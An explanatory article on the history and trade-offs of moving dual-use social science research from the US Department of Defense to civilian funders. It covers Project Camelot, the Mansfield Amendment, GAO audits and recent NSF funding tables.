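# Moving dual-use social science research between defence and civilian agencies

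## What does it mean to move social science out of a defence ministry?

Dual-use social science is research on human behaviour and societies whose results serve both military and civilian purposes. Political scientists, psychologists, anthropologists and economists do this research, mostly at universities, and governments fund much of it. The funders include defence bodies (defence ministries, armed services and military research agencies) and civilian agencies, which here means government funders outside defence and intelligence. Intelligence agencies also fund social science but belong to neither group.

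Americans have argued since the 1960s over whether the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) should hand its social science research to a civilian agency, usually the National Science Foundation (NSF). The debate began with Project Camelot, an Army study of revolutions that was cancelled in 1965 after a scandal. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required Pentagon research to relate to military functions. The question was still open when the Pentagon ended its main social science grant programme in 2025.

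Forecasting civil conflict is an example of dual-use social science. A team collects monthly records of protests, killings, coups and food prices in each district, and fits a statistical model that estimates the chance of fighting there over the coming year. A military command can use the forecast to plan an evacuation, and an aid agency can use it to decide where to store grain.

Research on extremist recruitment usually relies on interviews with former members and on what recruiters post online. A youth worker and an officer planning propaganda against an extremist group would both want to know who made the first approach and what the recruiter offered. The interview notes could also help somebody find the people in them.

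Another example is an experiment on how officers rely on machine advice. They sit at a simulated radar screen while software recommends whether to fire. The researchers make the software wrong in, say, one case in five, and count how often the officers follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Hospitals need the same knowledge about doctors and diagnostic software. But this experiment would be harder to move than the conflict forecast, which can run on public data, because it needs serving officers and only a defence body can supply them.

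### How the two kinds of funder work

The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, sorts its research and development budget by how close the work is to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists eight codes, from 6.1 (basic research) to 6.8 (software pilot programmes). Codes 6.1 to 6.3 came to $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 13 per cent of the total. The Pentagon's main social science grants sat in 6.1, which it defines as the study of fundamentals "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (6.2) starts from a need already identified. The White House budget office uses nearly the same definition of basic research for every agency, as Gonzalez (2014) noted in *The National Science Foundation*. On paper, then, a 6.1 project is the kind of work that NSF exists to fund, which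 is a large part of why a move looks feasible.

The practice differs more than the definitions do. The fullest public account of how the Pentagon picks social science projects is the US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020), a review of the grant programme the Pentagon launched in 2008. The Secretary of Defense's office cannot issue grants, so the Army, Navy and Air Force each issue them through a research office of their own. For a professor, the most important person is the programme manager at one of these three offices.

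Under the rules in force in 2018, programme managers asked people in their service for topics and then refined the list with the Secretary's staff. Researchers could send in a short "white paper". The programme manager read it with at least one subject expert and helped decide who should write a full proposal; that year 192 white papers led to 52 full proposals. The manager then recruited a panel of four or five people, typically some outside academics and at least one Defense Department employee. The published criteria gave equal weight to scientific merit and relevance to the department, though the National Academies found that panels looked at merit first and that policy relevance could settle a tie. Senior officials made the final choice. After that the grant belonged to the service, whose programme manager received the progress reports. The central office that ran the programme had no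 direct access to those reports.

NSF funds science generally and has no operational task that the research must serve, whereas a mission agency, such as the Pentagon or the Department of Justice, pays for research to help it do its job. The distinction is not absolute, since the 1950 law that created NSF lists national defence among its purposes. NSF publishes calls for proposals, some of which name no topic, and anyone eligible may compete. Its programme directors recruit peer reviewers, who are independent specialists, mainly academics. The reviewers judge proposals on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefit to society, and the programme director then makes a recommendation. When Gonzalez described the system in 2014, a division director usually made the final decision, but in May 2025 Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions* reported that the agency intended to eliminate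 those divisions.

University research administrators were more critical of the Pentagon's proposal process than researchers were. Of 79 administrators in the National Academies' survey, 75 per cent found the process harder than NSF's. Of 41 researchers who knew both the Pentagon programme and NSF grants, only 12 per cent were less satisfied with the Pentagon's process. The administrators do the paperwork, and the researchers had all won Pentagon money, which may have influenced their answers.

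Moving money permanently between the Pentagon and NSF requires changes to two bills, because Congress funds the agencies through separate appropriations, which are laws that give an agency money for a stated purpose. The Pentagon is funded under the defence act, and NSF usually under the act for commerce, justice and science.

### Four arrangements, and one grant carried through them

"Moving" a programme can mean several things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A political scientist at a state university has a three-year, $1.5 million grant from the Office of Naval Research to forecast civil conflict. The size is realistic, since the National Academies put the average grant in the Pentagon's programme at about that much over three to four years. After one year, she has spent $500,000, employs two junior researchers and expects another $1 million. Under her agreement, the university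 keeps the data and the Navy may copy and use them. The Navy has also lent her unpublished patrol reports.

In a transfer with funds, the programme moves to another agency and Congress raises that agency's budget to pay for it. Nearly everything can move, including the money, the programme manager (if willing), the power to choose the next round of topics, and the sponsor's right to copy the data. The researcher's remaining $1 million moves from the defence appropriation to NSF's. She signs a new agreement, sends her reports to a different office and may notice few other changes. However, the patrol reports remain the Navy's property. NSF has no claim on them, and the Navy could ask for them back.

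Cancellation and reapplication is much harder on the researcher. The defence body drops the project and she must compete for money at another agency. No funds or staff transfer, and NSF applies its own criteria and has no obligation to support the project. The university keeps its data, but NSF gains no rights over them unless it makes an award. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) puts the expected funding rate for research grant proposals in fiscal 2025 at 18 per cent, with an average award of $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in all. The researcher has lost $1 million, and her 18 per cent chance of a new grant is worth about $104,000 on average. This estimate is rough, because the rate covers every field of science and a scholar who has already won one competition may well beat it. Even if her odds were twice as high, her expected loss would still be about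 $800,000.

Under a joint programme, one agency supplies money or topics and another helps to select or manage the grants. The Pentagon and NSF tried this in the first years of the Minerva Research Initiative. The money stays in the defence budget even if NSF handles the payments. Both agencies keep their staff, and they negotiate the topics. Our researcher keeps her $1 million as long as the Navy keeps paying. An NSF panel may judge her next application, both sponsors may want reports and access to the data, and the loan of the patrol reports can continue. She still depends on the defence budget, because NSF has no money set aside to replace the Pentagon's share if the Pentagon withdraws it.

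The last possibility is abolition, in which the programme closes and no other agency takes up the subject. The unspent $1 million stays with the Pentagon or returns to the Treasury, the programme manager gets other duties, and no official chooses research topics. The data remain at the university but become outdated as the junior researchers leave and nobody adds new months to the record. A command that still wants forecasts might buy them from a contractor as unpublished applied work, and outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the research had really ended.

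Abolition and cancellation look the same to the researcher when the letter arrives. They differ in whether another agency runs a competition that her project could win, which depends on who has money for social science.

### Who pays for federal social science

The latest full official figures are for fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. They come from the yearly *Federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D* and from *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions*, both published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the statistical office inside NSF. Obligations are sums that agencies have legally committed to spend. The table shows obligations in millions of dollars for the largest funders and for those closest to security questions.

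| Agency | Social science research | Basic social science research at universities | Psychology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 2,232.7 | 756.1 | 5,100.8 |
| Agriculture | 216.3 | 35.5 | 5.6 |
| Commerce | 186.8 | 0 | under 0.1 |
| National Science Foundation | 176.5 | 158.6 | 31.0 |
| Justice | 98.0 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Defense | 52.4 | 14.7 | 105.3 |
| Homeland Security | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
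| All federal agencies | 3,137.5 | 977.3 | 5,286.3 |

The health department accounts for 71 per cent of social science research, NSF for under 6 per cent and the Pentagon for under 2 per cent. Preliminary figures for 2025 in the centre's *Federal Funds for Research and Development* (2026) put the total slightly lower, at $3,053 million. The second column matters most for the arguments over moving 6.1 research, and there NSF outspent the Pentagon by nearly eleven to one. Across all research and development, by contrast, the Pentagon committed $97.9 billion and NSF $7.0 billion, according to the centre's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*.

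In psychology, by contrast, the Pentagon spent more than three times as much as NSF did, mostly through the Army. The experiment with officers and the radar screen would probably be counted as psychology, so the social science column alone understates the defence share of dual-use work.

The defence figures are also less reliable than the rest. When the National Academies tried to compare the Pentagon's social science programme with its peers, the department could not confirm how the service branches reported the programme's money to NSF. The committee thought inconsistencies were likely because the services organise their research differently from the NSF survey. The programme had been costing $20 million to $22 million a year, but the Pentagon reported only $14.7 million for all university basic social science in 2024. The programme may have shrunk, or some of the money may have been misclassified.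 The university table also has no line for the Army in any field, which is hard to believe because the Army has an office that makes grants to universities.

Secrecy also obscures the figures. Since fiscal 2011 the Pentagon has combined most of its smaller agencies into one line so that it can count classified work, according to the centre's *Notes associated with agencies included in the Survey of Federal Funds*. That line holds $12.1 million of the $14.7 million, and outsiders cannot break it down. The intelligence agencies don't have their own lines either.

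NSF's figures are sounder, but they predate the agency's announcement in April 2026 that it would close its Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences in fiscal 2027. NSF requested no money for the directorate, compared with $150 million in 2025. It planned to move all the affected staff to other parts of the agency, along with continuing grants that fit the administration's priorities. *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science* (Riddle, 2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Grant Witness, which found that the directorate had made only seven awards that year by 28 May, when it would normally make hundreds in a year. *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) reports that $1.5 billion of new NSF funding calls in August did not include the directorate.

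Researchers and scientific societies sued in November. In their complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'*, they point out that NSF was instructed in a January congressional report not to cut the directorate by more than 5 per cent. The directorate supplies nearly two-thirds of federal grants in its fields, according to NSF, as cited in Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. In the official table, NSF's share of basic social science at universities is 16 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure leaves out most health money, because NSF's share is 72 per cent without the health department. Unless the court intervenes, a defence programme moved to NSF now would arrive while the agency is closing the directorate meant to receive it.

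The dispute over moving social science out of a defence ministry involves three trade-offs. The first concerns budgets, since a civilian agency may take over a subject without receiving the money for it. The second is that a general science funder and a defence ministry choose research in different ways and serve different users. The third concerns secrecy, and how far a change of sponsor alters what researchers may publish.

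## Why did Project Camelot lead to calls for civilian control?

Project Camelot was a plan to predict revolutions. The Special Operations Research Office (SORO), which American University in Washington ran with Army money, worked on it in 1964 and 1965. The Army was preparing to help friendly governments fight guerrilla movements (counterinsurgency) and wanted to know in advance which societies were likely to break down and what might prevent it.

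*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) reconstructs Camelot's design from Army, State Department and university records. SORO's staff would spend the first year building a model from existing theory. They drew on the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who distinguished the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep social divisions, from the precipitants that set it off, such as the founding of an insurgent group. They would then test the model on 21 past conflicts, including the Argentine revolution of 1943 and the Turkish coup of 1960, and drop the hypotheses that failed. Field studies would follow in five countries that looked vulnerable. In February 1965 the likely candidates were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. A final study of a single country would test the model's predictive power.

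Project Camelot was to take three to four years, use 140 work-years of professional time and $4 to $6 million of defence money, and produce at least 40 reports. It was the largest American social science project since the war. SORO hired dozens of researchers. Its choice for director was Rex Hopper, a Brooklyn College sociologist who had studied Latin American revolutions since the 1930s. Seymour Deitchman, who oversaw counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon, recalled a smaller budget in *The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976). He wrote that the Army set aside about $500,000 for the first year, spent half of it, and planned on about $1 million a year for the next three or four years. His figures total $3.5 to $4.5 million, near the bottom of Rohde's range of $4 to $6 million.

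Camelot was dual-use. SORO told the Army that the project would help it plan "advisory and assistance operations" in developing countries. Several sociologists on the staff believed they were looking for peaceful alternatives to war. But the official task statement described a model to "predict and influence" social change, and it named the Army as sponsor.

Deitchman had doubts about the project well before the public heard of it. SORO's February 1965 plan called for collecting data for models nobody had yet specified, and it relied on outside consultants working in their spare time. He and a colleague privately decided to have Camelot cancelled if an August meeting of consultants did not produce a proper research plan.

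### The scandal in Chile

Chile was not on SORO's list. Hugo Nutini, a University of Pittsburgh anthropologist and paid SORO consultant, was going there on other business in the spring of 1965 and agreed to find out whether some research might be possible. He spoke to about 150 academics and officials, and told scholars there that the money came from the National Science Foundation.

Hopper, meanwhile, had sent the task statement to Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Santiago, and offered him $2,000 for a month's work at the August meeting. Galtung declined and showed the document to Chilean colleagues, who could see that Nutini had lied to them. On 12 June the Communist newspaper *El Siglo* ran the story under a headline about Yankees studying an invasion of Chile. Right-wing papers soon covered it as well, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation.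 The American ambassador, Ralph Dungan, had never heard of the project and cabled Washington to ask what it was. American marines had landed in the Dominican Republic only weeks earlier, so Latin American readers had little reason to trust the Army.

Nobody knows why Nutini lied. Rohde suggests that he may have wanted to look important, or to avoid the attacks that naming the Army would bring. If the second guess is right, Nutini already thought that a civilian sponsor would be more welcome abroad than a military one, which later became the main argument for moving such research to civilian agencies. His lie also weakened that argument by giving Chileans a reason to distrust the next American who said the money was civilian.

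On 27 June the *Washington Star* reported a feud between the Army and the State Department, using details from Dungan's classified cable. Senator Eugene McCarthy demanded an inquiry. On 8 July, hours before a House subcommittee opened hearings, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the project. The Pentagon's stated reason was that Camelot as designed would not produce the information it wanted. Deitchman admits that this was disingenuous about the uproar, but he thought it was a fair assessment of the project.

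### The Pentagon against the State Department

Rohde argues that a turf war between the Pentagon and the State Department ended Camelot. In 1965 the Pentagon had more than $20 million for social research, while the State Department's research bureau had $125,000. Diplomats thought the military was taking over foreign policy, and the controversy in Chile gave them a chance to push back. Deitchman agrees about their motive but is angrier about how they acted. He blames the State Department for the leaks and asks why nobody there called to raise concerns, since the Army had briefed its staff on Camelot at least a dozen times since August 1964.

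Rohde's documents partly contradict Deitchman's account. A State Department official did meet with Camelot's planners, but they discussed the scholarly design with him and he had no power to stop anything. In May 1965 the department learned that SORO might include French-Canadian separatism among its cases. It objected in writing, and the Army dropped the idea on 8 June. Deitchman was therefore wrong, in at least this case, to say that the diplomats never raised reservations with the Army. Before that summer, no rule required the Pentagon to clear research abroad with the State Department.

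On 2 August, President Lyndon Johnson told Secretary of State Dean Rusk, in a letter the State Department had drafted, to set up procedures to ensure the "propriety" of government-sponsored social science related to foreign policy. Rusk created a Foreign Affairs Research Council, made up entirely of State Department officials, to review projects.

Three months of bargaining followed over how much the council could control. The State Department had not yet proposed any rules when it refused to clear a policy study that the Pentagon wanted from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The refusal united Pentagon officials who had disagreed about whether to cooperate. In late August the department circulated draft rules under which it would weigh a project's value against its risks. The Bureau of the Budget took the Pentagon's side, on the principle that one department should not control work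 that Congress had paid another to do. The rules of November 1965 were a compromise. Defence and foreign-affairs agencies had to submit contract research for clearance if it involved foreign travel or contact with foreigners, but a project counted as cleared if the State Department did not reply within 15 days. General-purpose grants to universities were exempt, as was secret work done wholly inside the United States.

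Rohde found that the council refused only six of the 284 studies it reviewed in its first two years. It more often attached conditions, as it did to 40 per cent of projects in the first year, usually requiring a higher security classification or closer coordination with the embassy. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, later audited the council's record up to June 1970. GAO's *Need for Improved Review and Coordination of the Foreign Affairs Aspects* reports that the council had put conditions on about half the military projects and 44 per cent of those from foreign-affairs agencies such as the Agency for International Development (AID). The share was 17 per cent for domestic agencies, although they had to submit only the projects they themselves thought risky. Moving a study from the Army to an aid agency would therefore have done little to help it avoid diplomatic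 conditions.

The council asked only whether a project might embarrass the United States. It did not judge scientific merit or usefulness, and few of its staff had the training to do so. The review gave diplomats a say over where scholars went and whom they met, but it did not put the research under civilian control. The Pentagon still chose the topics, controlled the funding and hired the researchers.

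### What the scandal changed

Deitchman presents the outcome as a defeat. Congress cut $3 million from the services' behavioural and social science budgets for fiscal 1966, almost exactly the increase the Pentagon had planned. SORO prepared a journal on revolution but never distributed it. Two Latin American field projects ended early, and in his view the idea of a large, coordinated programme ended with them.

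Rohde is struck by how little changed. The Army lost its big project and the planned growth, but research on the same subject continued. The day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new task statement about the "predisposing factors" for Communist-inspired insurgency and told it to break the work into small studies. Deitchman's account supports hers, since he describes Pentagon guidance from that July that required any unclassified work to be divided into "individually innocent tasks".

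Rohde goes further, saying that the budgets soon resumed their climb. She cites $27 million for the Pentagon's foreign-area research in fiscal 1968, against $5 million for the State Department. Both figures are hard to reconcile with other sources. Deitchman gives the same $27 million for all the Pentagon's social and behavioural science in fiscal 1965, and says that only about $6 million of it concerned foreign countries, insurgency and military aid. GAO puts the Pentagon's foreign-affairs research at $6.2 million in fiscal 1970. If Deitchman's $6 million and GAO's $6.2 million cover roughly the same research, spending on foreign areas stayed flat. GAO also found that the State Department committed just $47,340 to outside research contracts in 1968. The $5 million most likely includes the department's own analysts, who according to Deitchman numbered about 300 and cost some $4.5 million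 a year.

Deitchman and Rohde disagree most sharply about how scholars reacted. Deitchman remembers a revolt in which social scientists turned on colleagues who had worked for the Pentagon and came to see counterinsurgency research as immoral. Rohde finds mostly support for Camelot in the letters, meetings and testimony of 1965 and 1966. At a joint meeting of anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists that December, the panel "demolished" a questioner who raised the ethics of military sponsorship. No American professional association publicly condemned the project. The State Department's review angered scholars most. The sociologist William Goode complained that official approval would make researchers look like the government's "vassals, lackeys".

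Rohde and Deitchman differ partly because they cover different periods. Rohde's evidence comes mainly from the first eighteen months, while Deitchman wrote in 1976 and looked back through the Vietnam War and the exposure of covert CIA funding of scholarship. His account is better supported for the anthropologists. In 1967 they voted twelve to one for a statement against clandestine work and against university contracts unrelated to teaching, research and public service. Deitchman says that this kept most of them out of Pentagon projects. But the same statement attacked the State Department's review as a potential censor, which fits Rohde's account. Her reading seems right for the period when Congress first took up civilian control. The pressure came mainly from diplomats and legislators, and many of the scholars involved were content with the Pentagon as a patron.

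### A foundation for the social sciences

At the House hearings, Representative Donald Fraser of Minnesota told SORO's director that the research was important and valuable, but that he "only wished" a civilian agency were sponsoring it, because the growth of poor countries was not mainly a military matter. This argument for civilian sponsorship did not rely on criticism of the Army. Fraser's subcommittee agreed that soldiers abroad needed such knowledge. It proposed a White House office to direct behavioural research across the government, but the office was never created.

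At a September 1965 meeting of the Social Science Research Council, which represents the disciplines, some social scientists asked whether NSF could instead supply the results that the Pentagon needed. Deitchman, who was there, gives two reasons for doubting that it could. First, NSF waited for scholars to propose subjects that interested them, whereas a military office needed answers to particular questions by a particular time. Somebody would still have had to turn the general findings into advice. Second, it would be dishonest for the Pentagon to pay NSF secretly and use it as a cover, but if Congress openly gave NSF money to do the Pentagon's research, foreigners would know they were answering the Pentagon's questions.

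The first objection is strong for applied work but weaker for a project like Camelot, much of which was theory and comparison of past cases. The second holds only if foreigners objected to the American government asking such questions, whichever agency paid. That is partly true, since after Camelot Latin Americans also suspected scholars funded by universities and foundations. But an openly civilian programme that published its results would at least have removed the link with an army that might intervene.

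Another failed project, Simpatico, drew Senator Fred Harris, an Oklahoma Democrat, into the debate. Two American researchers and a Colombian firm were asking villagers in Colombia what they thought of their government and army. The Colombian government had approved the work, and local researchers did most of the interviewing, so the project met the main conditions that experts had recommended for research abroad. In February 1966, during an election campaign, the opposition attacked the government for letting the people behind Camelot into the country. Harris questioned on the Senate floor whether the Pentagon should do social research at all. At hearings he held that summer, he said the whole US government spent about $35 million a year on social science in foreign countries. The head of the State Department's research bureau guessed that the Pentagon's share was roughly $12.5 million, and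 Harris later contrasted that sum with the State Department's "measly" $200,000.

His remedy was a bill, S. 836, to create a National Foundation for the Social Sciences with $20 million for its first year. That was about three times Deitchman's lower figure of $6 million for the Pentagon's research on foreign areas, but less than the Pentagon's whole budget for social and behavioural science. The foundation would also cover domestic subjects, so foreign research would have received only part of the money.

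Supporters of a separate social science foundation argued at the 1967 hearings that social scientists were second-class citizens at NSF, where natural scientists set the standards and received most of the money. They said a new foundation could fund controversial work and give scholars abroad a civilian sponsor they could name truthfully. NSF's director, Leland Haworth, preferred to build up social science within NSF. Opponents feared that a separate foundation would cut social scientists off from neighbouring fields, since psychology and anthropology, for example, are partly social and partly natural science.

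Critics also warned that a small agency that funded only social science would be an easy target. Deitchman's experience supports this. He once cancelled an unworkable radar project that had already cost more than a year's entire social research budget, and nobody outside his agency noticed. Yet he thought that spending $5,000 on a social study that looked useless could put a department's whole research budget at risk. An agency that funded only social science would have had no larger failures in the physical sciences to compare with its own.

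S. 836 never became law. Harris introduced a similar bill in 1969, and it did not pass either. Social scientists were divided over leaving NSF, and Congress had already found an alternative that did not require a new foundation. In July 1968 it amended NSF's charter to name the social sciences among the fields the agency should support. NSF had funded some social science since the 1950s under the heading of "other sciences", so the change mostly wrote existing practice into law. The amendment also let NSF support applied research, which met part of Deitchman's objection. It allowed the Secretaries of State and Defense to ask NSF for particular projects, provided the work was unclassified, NSF disclosed who had requested it, and the requesting department paid where feasible.

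This last provision was an open version of the arrangement that Deitchman had thought unworkable. It allowed the Pentagon to put its questions through a civilian agency but did not require it to. The amendment also reserved no money for social science. Harris had asked for a new institution with a budget, but social scientists got a firmer legal footing in an existing institution.

### Could the State Department take over the work?

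The State Department had the best claim to research on foreign societies because it was in charge of foreign policy, but it had rarely paid for any. According to GAO, its outside research contracts never exceeded $120,000 in any year between fiscal 1962 and 1969. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences blamed the "low value placed on research" in the department. Congress was also partly responsible, since even the budget for the department's own analysts had trouble getting through the House.

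In July 1969 a Senate committee reported on the defence bill that later included section 203, the Mansfield Amendment. The report called on the Pentagon to hand over $4 million for foreign-area projects that mattered more to other agencies, particularly the State Department. After the first year, those agencies were to ask Congress for the money themselves. This was close to a transfer with funds, except that later funding depended on requests the agencies had yet to make.

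The Pentagon agreed in June 1970 to give the State Department $483,000, about an eighth of that sum. The department had obligated only $72,000 for outside research in fiscal 1970. It had $724,000 to spend in fiscal 1971, but two-thirds of that came from the Pentagon and only $241,000 from the department's own appropriation. GAO thought the department's request for extra money "rather modest" for an agency that had relied so heavily on other people's research.

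The table shows obligations in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 1970 figures come from GAO. The later figures come from a government newsletter that Barbara W. Morlet, a State Department official, sent to the CIA with a request for data (Morlet, 1977, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Barbara W. Morlet*).

| Fiscal year | State: outside research contracts | State: all foreign-affairs research | Defense: foreign-affairs research |
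|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| 1971 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 4.5 |
| 1972 | 0.91 | 2.18 | 5.3 |
| 1973 | 0.66 | 1.57 | 5.0 |
| 1974 | 0.84 | 2.22 | 2.4 |
| 1975 | 0.49 | 1.86 | 3.3 |

The $0.44 million for 1971 is lower than GAO's $724,000 because it counts only what the department had committed by the end of the year. Some of the difference probably went into the following year's total.

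Between 1970 and 1975 the Pentagon's spending fell by about $2.9 million a year, and the State Department's outside research contracts rose by about $0.4 million. On that measure the department replaced roughly 14 per cent of the Pentagon's cut. The middle column looks better, but 72 per cent of the department's 1975 total came from its cultural bureau, largely for exchange scholars and study centres abroad. GAO had said in 1970 that similar grants did nothing directly to support foreign policy.

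In fiscal 1975 the State Department's outside research office, which was supposed to serve foreign policymakers, had less than half a million dollars. Other civilian agencies spent far more on foreign-affairs research, with AID spending $10.7 million and NSF $5.4 million. AID funded research on economic development, including $3.1 million on population, because it had development programmes to run. NSF supported basic research and some applied work on domestic problems.

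## What did the Mansfield Amendment move, and what did it end?

The Mansfield Amendment was a single sentence in a defence bill, section 203 of the US Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Pentagon from spending its fiscal 1970 research money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The test applied to every science, from particle physics to sociology.

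Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Senate majority leader, thought university scientists depended too much on the military. Citing NSF figures, he said the Pentagon wanted $311 million for academic basic research in fiscal 1970, compared with $277 million for NSF. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (February 1970) reports that he hoped to bring the Pentagon's figure down to a quarter of NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971. If NSF's budget stayed the same, the Pentagon would have to cut about $240 million. To keep the total unchanged, NSF's budget would have to grow by about $190 million. Even Mansfield, the amendment's sponsor, did not insist that another agency take over the work. He left that choice to the president and Congress, and added that a smaller total "would not be a national calamity".

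John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, replied that the $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it secret. He explained that NSF could not simply do the job for the Pentagon because Pentagon project officers met their researchers often, heard about results early and could change a programme's direction. NSF staff could do the same only if they attended military briefings, programme reviews and laboratory visits. Otherwise, Foster wrote, NSF would be an "unnecessary and ineffective middleman". Deitchman had made much the same objection about social science in 1965. Some people who wanted a bigger NSF also disliked the amendment. George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser, told senators in April 1970 that NSF needed at least $50 million more. But he also wanted mission agencies to stay close to basic research, according to Physics Today's *Daddario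 and Kennedy Recommend Boosts in NSF Budget*.

To keep their Pentagon money under the amendment, professors needed a written statement of their work's military purpose. Many had described the same work on campus as pure science, and they now expected to have to explain themselves to militant students. Such a statement could do more harm to a scholar who interviewed people abroad, because the same kind of document had exposed Camelot in Chile.

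### The review of 6,600 projects

In December 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, ordered project managers to write these statements and to end any project that failed the test. Mansfield asked GAO to check how they had done this. The table gives the results from GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970). The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), renamed DARPA in 1972, is the Pentagon's agency for long-range research.

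| Defence body | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 | $8.8 million |

Only 220 of the 434 disqualified projects had any fiscal 1970 money. Their total was $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the $379 million the Pentagon had for basic research that year. The immediate effect was smaller still, because $6.6 million of that was for in-house work or projects that already had their funds. The Pentagon cancelled plans to spend the other $2.2 million.

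The longer-term loss was larger, because the Pentagon usually funded projects for about a year at a time and then renewed them. The 72 Air Force projects in this group had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and GAO thought many would have continued to receive support.

GAO mainly criticised the Pentagon for giving its reviewers no guidance. An official in Foster's office said there should be no specific criteria. Others told GAO that nearly any project could pass if its manager found "the proper phrases". As a result, decisions varied. An Army office in North Carolina rejected 28 projects funded with fiscal 1970 money, and headquarters reinstated half of them. In the Navy, six officials reviewed each project in turn. The first two rejected only five of 200 general physics projects, but 47 had been rejected by the end. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior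 official restored 73 because nobody on the review team had worked in astronomy.

When the services did reject a project, they usually said either that it was too far from any application or that the problem was not specifically military and belonged to a civilian agency. The second reason made sense for a rabies vaccine study that the Air Force dropped, because the National Institutes of Health had supported rabies research for more than 30 years and was already paying the same investigator. It made less sense in fields that a civilian agency could claim but had hardly any money to support.

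### Social science under the test

Since 1966 the Air Force had spent $229,585 on a study of violent protest and broad social movements. The researchers developed methods and theory using nineteenth-century public records and historical documents from one western and one Asian society. The Air Force hoped its planners could use the results to predict social change. Its review panel disqualified the study as more relevant to the State Department and said that department should continue it.

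The panel's hope was unlikely to be met, because the study had cost about $57,000 a year, roughly four-fifths of what the State Department committed to all its outside research in fiscal 1970. GAO recorded the hope but no offer from the department.

Social science does not seem to have fared worse than other fields, at least in the Navy. The Navy apparently dropped 14 of its 171 behavioural and social science projects, or about 8 per cent, slightly below its rate for all sciences. It also ended a 14-year study of how animals learn skilled movements, on the ground that the subjects were rats and primates, not people.

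ARPA disqualified none of its projects. Its director told Congress that the agency had already reviewed all its work in 1967 and 1968 and turned it towards military needs. Its test was also easier than the services', since a project needed only one possible military application. GAO was not convinced, and listed 15 behavioural projects, some with titles that it thought suggested a doubtful link to any military function. The 15 projects had at least $4.6 million in funding in fiscal 1970, more than half the total for all the projects that the three services disqualified across every science.

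The most expensive project was a plan to build computer tools for behavioural scientists at two universities. ARPA had already provided about $4.1 million and intended to spend another $5.5 million. The tools would let a researcher combine data from many sources, run statistical tests and build models. In its statement of relevance, ARPA listed many military uses. It suggested that, with the right data, analysts could find out why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many aircraft, or plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes behind enemy lines. GAO replied that the project would develop methods for both military and civilian research, and that Congress had told NSF in 1968 to support this kind of work.

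Two other ARPA projects were early versions of the conflict forecasting described at the start. One, which had received $653,000, tried to link a country's wealth, size and power to the alliances it would join and the wars it would fight five to ten years later. The other, at $865,000, was building an archive of data on foreign countries for models that would anticipate international conflict. GAO thought both might suit the State Department better.

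These projects are hard to distinguish in principle from the Air Force's study of protest. All of them promised forecasts for military planners. ARPA had somewhat better evidence of use, since it had briefed some planners on the forecasts of war. But the Air Force panel had rejected the protest study because its subject belonged to the State Department, not because it was useless, and GAO said the same about the subjects of ARPA's projects. The protest study would probably have survived if ARPA had paid for it.

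NSF was only slightly better placed than the State Department to take over such work. The annual report of the National Science Foundation (1972) shows that the agency spent $1.19 million on political science projects in fiscal 1970 and $15.4 million on all the social sciences. ARPA gave the computer project alone about $2 million that year. To take on all 15 behavioural projects, NSF would have had to increase its social science grants by more than a quarter.

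### How long the rule lasted

The strict test applied to one year's funding. In May 1970 the House voted to drop it, after its Armed Services Committee warned that the rule would harm research that national security would depend on in five to ten years. In July, Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported that Mansfield was fighting to keep the test.

The compromise came in October, in the US Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970). Section 204 dropped the words "direct and apparent" and "specific". A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the Secretary of Defense. Section 205 stated the "sense of the Congress" that the government should spend more on basic research and that NSF should provide a larger share of it. This statement was not binding and came with no money.

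Congress wrote the "potential relationship" rule into the permanent US Code in 1988, according to the notes in the *2016 US Code* (2016), and rewrote the section twice in the 1990s. A later version, in the US Code's *Research and development projects*, lets the Pentagon pay for research that its responsibilities require and that is "of potential interest to the Department of Defense", a test most studies of war or unrest would pass.

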